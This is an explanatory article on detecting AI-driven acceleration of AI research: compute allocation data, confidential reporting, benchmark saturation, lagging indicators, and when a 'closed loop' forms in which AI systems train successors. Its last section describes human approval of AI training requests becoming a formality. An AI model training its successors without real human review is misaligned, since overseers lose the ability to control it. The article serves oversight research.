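The attribution test depends on how a company divides its chips between training, experiments and AI systems that do research. Outsiders can't see this, though they can estimate the company's staff and total computing power from public sources. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on running AI for research. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

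Only the companies can test unreleased models on real training problems, or say when staff began using each model. They could also withhold a new model from some teams for a few weeks, though this would slow their progress somewhat.

The most informative figures are often those companies least want to publish. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate how companies divide their compute and use AI in major decisions as highly sensitive. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly releasing only totals for the whole industry. Such totals would protect trade secrets, but they could also hide one company that had pulled far ahead. Companies might understate how much they had automated for fear of government intervention, so the researchers suggest having independent organisations collect some of the data. METR has already received some confidential evidence for its review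 of Anthropic's February risk report, in a private supplement with some results of the company's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

### False alarms and missed onsets

Publicity can cause a false alarm, because companies often announce discoveries made with AI whose importance is hard to judge. METR therefore focused on the total number of discoveries, whoever made them, since a real acceleration should raise the total. But totals can still include a lot of minor work. According to figures METR quotes from the security company VulnCheck, newly disclosed flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while those known to have been used in attacks rose by only 10%. That gap may narrow, since attacks can come months or years after disclosure.

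Benchmarks that models have nearly mastered can also make ability appear to jump. On the curve used earlier to explain AECI, with the same slope, a rise from 50% to 51% on one benchmark corresponds to a 0.4-point gain in ability. A rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to a 7-point gain, almost half a year of progress at Anthropic's old pace. On a 100-question test, one lucky answer would be enough to produce that rise. Including enough harder benchmarks in the same index would reduce the error.

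Outsiders could also miss a real acceleration. Chan and colleagues note that companies use new systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research before anyone outside noticed. Testing public models may not reveal this, because the public version of a model can be less helpful than the internal one. According to an Anthropic safety document quoted by METR, the company deliberately limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help people develop leading AI models.

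Delays matter more as the pace rises. If Birch published its results six months late, outsiders would learn about model 4 after the company had finished model 5 and less than two weeks before it finished model 6. Most of the 14 proposed indicators also lag, since they measure automation that has already happened. Tests of what a model can do give earlier warning, but it is harder to predict from them how much a company's research will speed up.

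### Is there a moment when it begins?

One objection to all these tests is that recursive self-improvement has no single starting point. AI takes over research gradually, and a burst of acceleration may stall and resume. Chan and colleagues want companies to report data that would help detect the onset of an intelligence explosion, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet defined one precisely.

The objection is right about acceleration, and claiming that it began in a particular month would be false precision. Evaluators can still report how much the pace rose with each model and how uncertain that figure is. The useful finding about Alder and Birch is that Birch's pace rises by about 15% per model, which doesn't depend on choosing a start date.

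A closed loop should be easier to date, because somebody at the company has to let AI systems train a successor without asking a person. But if staff approve every request within seconds, the loop has in practice closed, even though the rules still require a human decision. A company could check for this by having an AI submit some deliberately bad proposals for training runs and counting how many its staff reject.
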